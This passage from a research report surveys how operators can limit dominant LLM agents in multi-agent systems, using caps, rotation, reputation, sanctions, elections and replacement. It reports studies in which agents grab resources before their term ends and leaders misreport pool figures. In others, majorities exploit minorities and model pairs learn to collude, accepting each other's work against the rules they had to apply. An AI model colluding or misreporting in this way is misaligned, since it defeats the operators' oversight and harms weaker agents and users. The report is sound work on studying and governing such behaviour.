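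The real decision is only a rough guide to which side was right, and the study had no teams of equals for comparison. Teams of equals can also ignore what one member knows. In another Anthropic experiment, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that favoured the right one. Groups running on most models chose correctly in 17–36% of cases, and groups running on Mythos 5 in about 85%.

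*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points out that objections can fail because nobody voices them or because nobody changes their mind. Recording each agent's answer before the discussion helps tell these cases apart. Agents should also be able to see their own first answers. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), one small model gave in to a wrong majority on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. The operator should also plant some wrong objections, because otherwise a leader that gives in to every objection would pass the test.

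To test whether a leading agent can lose its position, the operator can replace it with a weaker model under the same name partway through a series of tasks and count how many tasks pass before its influence falls. If the others keep deferring, the position no longer depends on performance. A second layer of review does not guarantee that a bad decision will be reversed. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, a senior chair checked the first chair's recommendation against the same paper and reviews, and agreed with it in 933 of 944 cases.

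Workers may be unable to challenge an orchestrator because they usually see only their own part of the task, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains. Yet *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examined four kinds of agent system and attributed only 32.4% of failures to individual workers and most of the rest to the orchestrator. An orchestrator would be easier to replace if at least one worker could see the whole task and call for a new orchestrator.

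## Rules that limit dominant agents

An operator who finds harmful dominance in a group of agents cannot always retrain them with different rewards, because the models may belong to another company. But the operator controls the software that connects the agents, and can use it to decide how much each agent can take, which others it has to deal with, and whether they can overrule it.

### Caps and turns

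A cap on how much one agent may take limits its control of resources. The strongest agent stays just as strong but gains less from its strength. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, capping the last mover at $30 was enough to save the shared pool in GPT-5's groups.

That cap was still too loose to guarantee that the pool would survive. Four agents that each took 30 dollars would empty the pool of 120 in one round, and several models did lose the pool under a boss. A full pool could replace 60 dollars a round, so a limit of 15 dollars each would have protected it however much the agents tried to take. Such a strict cap is wasteful, because an agent with urgent work cannot use what the others leave. A cap also fails if an agent can start copies of itself and each copy gets its own allowance, so the operator may need to set one combined limit for an agent and all its copies.

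Rotation spreads the advantage of a position among the agents. Suppose four agents stay within 60 dollars a round, with the last mover taking 30 and the others taking 10 each. Over 12 rounds, a permanent last mover takes 360 dollars and each of the others takes 120, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If the agents take turns moving last, each ends up with 180. Rotation doesn't protect the pool, though. If the last mover can take everything, the first greedy agent to get the role ends the game for everyone, so rotation has to be combined with a cap on how much an agent can take.

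Agents also need to know whose turn it is. In the game with the lever and the door, groups that shared the losses more widely did badly because they had no such signal, which a scheduler can provide. Even with a scheduler, an agent may take as much as it can before its term ends, as GPT-4o's kings did in the last round. Rotation also gives weak agents the role as often as strong ones, which matters little for a place in a queue but a great deal for a job like checking a proof.

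### The right to refuse a partner

Subordinate primates put up with more from dominant ones when they have more to lose by leaving. A rule that lets AI agents refuse or change partners gives them less to lose. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents saw how possible partners had behaved, chose one and then played a social dilemma with it. They learned to cooperate even though each agent learned only from its own reward.

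Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out when this should happen. In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives its partner b points and gives up c points itself. A pair stays together only if both cooperate, and otherwise the agent gets a new partner at random. Cooperating therefore costs something now but may keep a good partner. Keeping that partner is worth something only if it is likely to be better than a random replacement, so the agents have to differ in how often they cooperate. When an agent plays two rounds between updates, cooperation rises if

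b × variance > 2c,

where the variance is that of the agents' probabilities of cooperating. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and b must be more than 12.5 times c. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and cooperation declines however large b is. Longer series of rounds make the condition easier to meet, but some variation is always necessary.

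In a group made up of copies of one model, an agent gains nothing by leaving one partner for another if all the copies treat their partners alike.

A rule that lets agents choose their partners may not let them refuse one. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), agents chose partners by reputation, and the chosen agent could not decline. Popular agents played more often and so gained an advantage. Under the same rule, a bully could pick the weakest partner every time. Partner choice protects a subordinate only if the subordinate can decline and loses less by declining than by yielding.

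None of these models gave one partner more power than the other, so they are evidence that partner choice protects against exploitation between equals, but only indirect evidence that it protects against dominance.

### Reputation

Agents can avoid a bad partner more easily if others have told them about it. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each meeting, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to gossip about it and whether to stay in contact. The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative at the end of a prisoner's dilemma and an investment trust game.

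| System | Prisoner's dilemma | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 17% |

Agents with good reputations formed clusters and left exploiters at the edge of the network. Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive in the scenario where the researchers measured its tone. A group whose members seldom pass on complaints will be slow to learn about a bully.

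Reputation helped much less in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among six models. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7% without any of these and 32% when they could see a partner's recent actions. The average was only 23% when they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. It was 59% when the models kept the same partner for many rounds.

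Partner choice may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Ren and colleagues' agents could drop partners, while *CoopEval* assigned each agent a new partner at random every round, so agents never lost partners over a bad reputation. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the models and instructions also differed.

Reputation can also create a hierarchy, because agents with good ratings get more work and so more ratings. Letting old records expire should weaken this feedback, as with the scheduler described earlier, but it also removes the record of old offences.

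### Punishment by the weak and by the strong

Sanctions reduce what a dominant agent gains from its rank. If it loses more than it takes, it has no reason to keep taking. Whether subordinates can impose losses that large depends on which agents can punish without losing too much themselves.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven agents repeatedly chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Each agent got 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and the software multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within the group. Members of the sanctioning group had another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target.

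If all seven agents join that group, one that contributes nothing gains about 15.4 tokens more than if it contributed everything. The other six can make free-riding unprofitable by spending one token each on punishment, which takes 18 tokens from the free-rider. Together, the six could take 360 tokens from one offender, which could take only 60 from them. This advantage depends on equal budgets. If one agent had 60 tokens to spend on punishment and the others had 5 each, it could take 180 tokens from them, and they could take only 90 from it. Such unequal budgets could easily arise where agents pay for sanctions out of their earnings.

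The experiment did not test such a system, and its models seldom punished. Human players in the original version gave about 1.7 punishments for every reward, while every model gave fewer punishments than rewards. Llama-3.3-70B's agents contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens and nearly always joined the sanctioning group, but they gave only about 6 punishments per 100 rewards, so their cooperation is weak evidence that the threat of punishment restrained anyone. The software also gave the agents new identifiers each round, which made it difficult to retaliate against a particular punisher, as a dominant agent could in a lasting group with known names.

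Learning agents have already turned a possible sanction into a weapon, as they did with the beam in the apple-gathering games.

A penalty can also be too small. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over by the second round when the researchers left the size of penalties to the language model. When the researchers set high penalties themselves, agents switched to cooperative strategies. An operator should therefore set the size of penalties and give every agent the same budget for imposing them, or impose them itself.

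### Electing a leader

Voting lets subordinates act together without first building an alliance. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim, the shared-resource simulation described earlier. In groups of eight agents, four candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive each proposed a harvesting plan, and the other four voted. The winner's plan guided the group but wasn't binding. Only the leader saw how much each agent had actually taken, and it wrote the report that the others read.

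On average across the models, groups with elections lasted 129% longer than groups without leaders and 35% longer than groups with one permanent leader. But results differed greatly between permanent leaders. The table shows GPT-4o's results in runs of at most six rounds. An equality score of 1 means that all agents harvested the same amount.

| Leader | Rounds survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|
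| None | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent, concerned for the group | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 0.78 |

Having a good permanent leader worked better than holding elections, but having a bad one worked far worse. Elections are therefore best seen as a safeguard against a bad leader when the operator does not know how good its leader is.

The elections also left losing candidates free to harvest as much as they liked. In groups with one candidate of each type, competitive candidates rarely won votes but harvested 11.5 units a round, while altruistic ones harvested 4.7. Part of the benefit may not come from voting, because the leaderless groups had no members with altruistic personalities. Choosing the leader at random from the same four candidates would show how much voting adds.

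### Voting on rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) made votes binding. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. They could propose laws as short programs. The software tested each law on a copy of the fishery, showed the agents the effects and, if a majority approved, applied the law in every later round.

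When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% across eight models. This gain is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Catch limits were the most common proposal, at 47% of the total, and 35% of them passed.

When the fishery shrank until it could supply only 28 of the 35 units that the five agents needed each round, lawmaking hardly helped, because no cap could make up the shortage. Just 2.5% of groups survived without starvation. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised survival to 15%, but the increase could be due to chance. Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury raised survival to 27.5%, mostly because the agents voted to share them out.

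Majorities can dominate too. In *LLM Economist* (2025), agents elected a tax planner by majority vote every year. Leaders changed, but majorities also exploited the minority. The veto described earlier protects minorities from such exploitation, but it also causes many agreements to fail.

Tewolde and colleagues tested a more limited kind of authority. Their agents proposed and voted for a *mediator*, a program that makes decisions for any agent that delegates to it. Although a mediator concentrates decisions in one place, its plan was public and could not change after the vote, and agents could still decide for themselves. With mediators, the models reached 70% on the scale described above, more than with repeated play or reputation. Only binding contracts did better (80%).

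### Voting an agent out

If rules do not restrain a dominant agent, the group or its operator can remove it. Rehm's agents rarely did so. Laws to remove a named agent made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed.

Rehm then took one law from an earlier run and varied what voters saw. The law passed 8% of the time when it would remove a named agent at once, and 55% when it would remove an unnamed agent in a later round. The delay mattered more than the anonymity, since the law passed only 15% of the time when it would remove an unnamed agent at once. Most voters understood the delayed law, and two-thirds mentioned the removal in their reasons.

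These agents were deciding whom a hungry group should drop, not whether to restrain a dominant agent, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, the results suggest that a group should agree on grounds for removal before any agent meets those grounds. For example, a law could suspend any agent that exceeds its cap three times. But a dominant agent could exploit the delay between passing a law and applying it to win support for a law that will later be used against its rivals.

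Procedure also affected how the agents voted. When a note told them that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning, none of which the law provided, support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the removed agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points.

### Replacing an agent, and the parakeets

Removing a dominant agent does not change what made its position powerful, so an operator who replaces it without changing the permissions or rewards can expect a similar successor. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of language models learned to accept each other's work based on a summary, even though this broke the rules they had to apply. When the researchers replaced one member of a pair but kept rewarding collusion, the replacement soon colluded too. With two of the three models tested, it did so faster than a new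 pair.

The rest of the group matters too. In the best recent experiment on this, van der Marel, Francis and colleagues (*Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*, 2026) watched 51 captive monk parakeets in four groups and recorded 118,219 aggressive acts. In three of the groups, they removed one bird at a time, chosen by its rank, and returned it after eight days.

The researchers sorted each group's aggression into three patterns. Birds might attack anyone ranked below them, mainly those just below them, or mainly those far below them, which the researchers call *bullying*. Before the experiments began, the groups they observed kept to one pattern. Once the researchers started removing and returning birds, the patterns shifted about 30 times. Roughly half of these shifts came directly after a bird had left or come back. The total amount of aggression did not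 clearly change.

The return of a top-ranked bird had the most striking effect. In eight of nine cases, the group switched to bullying or continued it. After a top bird was removed, birds attacked anyone below them in five of nine cases. Returning birds of all ranks received an average of 533 attacks over three days, compared with 218 for birds that had held a similar rank just before the return. Earlier work on the same experiments had found that none of the returning birds regained its old rank. The others had settled their relationships while it was away, and this recent history mattered more than the bird's own qualities.

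People who replace AI agents should track who loses contests as well as how many contests occur. A count of conflicts would have missed most of what happened to the parakeets, and a change in a group's dominant agents could likewise shift losses to its weakest members. Bringing back an old agent, for instance after a failed update, may also disturb a group more than removing it did.

The comparison with AI agents is weak in several ways. The researchers always returned the same bird, so they did not test replacing it with a stranger. The birds remembered the new relationships they had formed over eight days, but LLM agents without a record of past exchanges would not remember theirs. If the software restores a returning agent's permissions, the agent regains its position at once, even if the others have formed new relationships in its absence. The bird experiment itself also has a problem,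 because the researchers caught every bird on removal days but handled only one on return days.

The parakeets that stayed behind changed how they treated the bird that had been away, whereas the experienced agents in Rachum and colleagues' groups kept their old habits and so formed the same hierarchy again. An operator could test which of these LLM agents are more like by removing the leading agent, clearing the other agents' records in half the runs, and comparing the ranks that form next.

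### Proposals for economies of agents

Some proposals would govern whole economies of agents. AgentCity, a 2026 design by Anbang Ruan and Xing Zhang, calls for a constitution with a separation of powers, in which different parties make the rules, carry them out and judge disputes about them. Rehm notes that the paper reports no completed evaluation.

Rehm proposes making safety a property of the institutions that agents build, as well as of each agent. This idea has had a first test, in groups of five agents that shared one fishery. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* warns that dominant agents may exploit weaker ones, manipulate information and concentrate power. It recommends testing groups under unequal power, which would provide evidence more than a remedy.

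Modified versions of existing simulations could test a small part of the separation of powers. Borah's misreporting kings both announced the size of the pool and took from it. Faulkner and colleagues' elected leaders also harvested, and only they saw the true figures. In a new version, an agent that cannot harvest would report the figures. If peasants then take sensible amounts and the pool lasts longer, separating reporting from harvesting has helped. The test should also let the reporter and the king talk in private, because the separation fails if they collude.

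| Rule | Cause it acts on | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on what one agent takes | Control of resources | GPT-5's pool survived a capped leader but not an uncapped one in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* | The cap is too loose, or copies get around it |
| Rotation of roles or access | Advantage of a fixed position | Indirect, from games of Chicken and the lever game | Holders grab before their turn ends, and weak agents get demanding roles |
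| Right to refuse or change partners | Cost of leaving | A proof by Russell and colleagues, for agents with equal power | All possible partners behave alike |
| Reputation | Difficulty of spotting exploiters | Strong in Ren and colleagues, weak in Tewolde and colleagues | Popular agents gain a growing lead |
| Punishment by other agents | Payoff to rank | Equal budgets only, in *Corrupted by Reasoning* | The strong can punish more than the weak |
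| Elections | Subordinates' difficulty in acting together | Longer survival in Faulkner and colleagues | Losing candidates still take more, and leaders can misreport |
| Votes on binding rules | Subordinates' difficulty in acting together | Some benefit when fish were plentiful in Rehm | Majorities exploit minorities, and no law makes up for scarcity |
| Removal or replacement | One agent's behaviour or history | Indirect, from parakeets in van der Marel and colleagues and pairs of models in *Sticky Collusion* | The same rewards produce a similar successor |
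| Separation of powers | Control of both resources and information | Untested | The separate agents collude |
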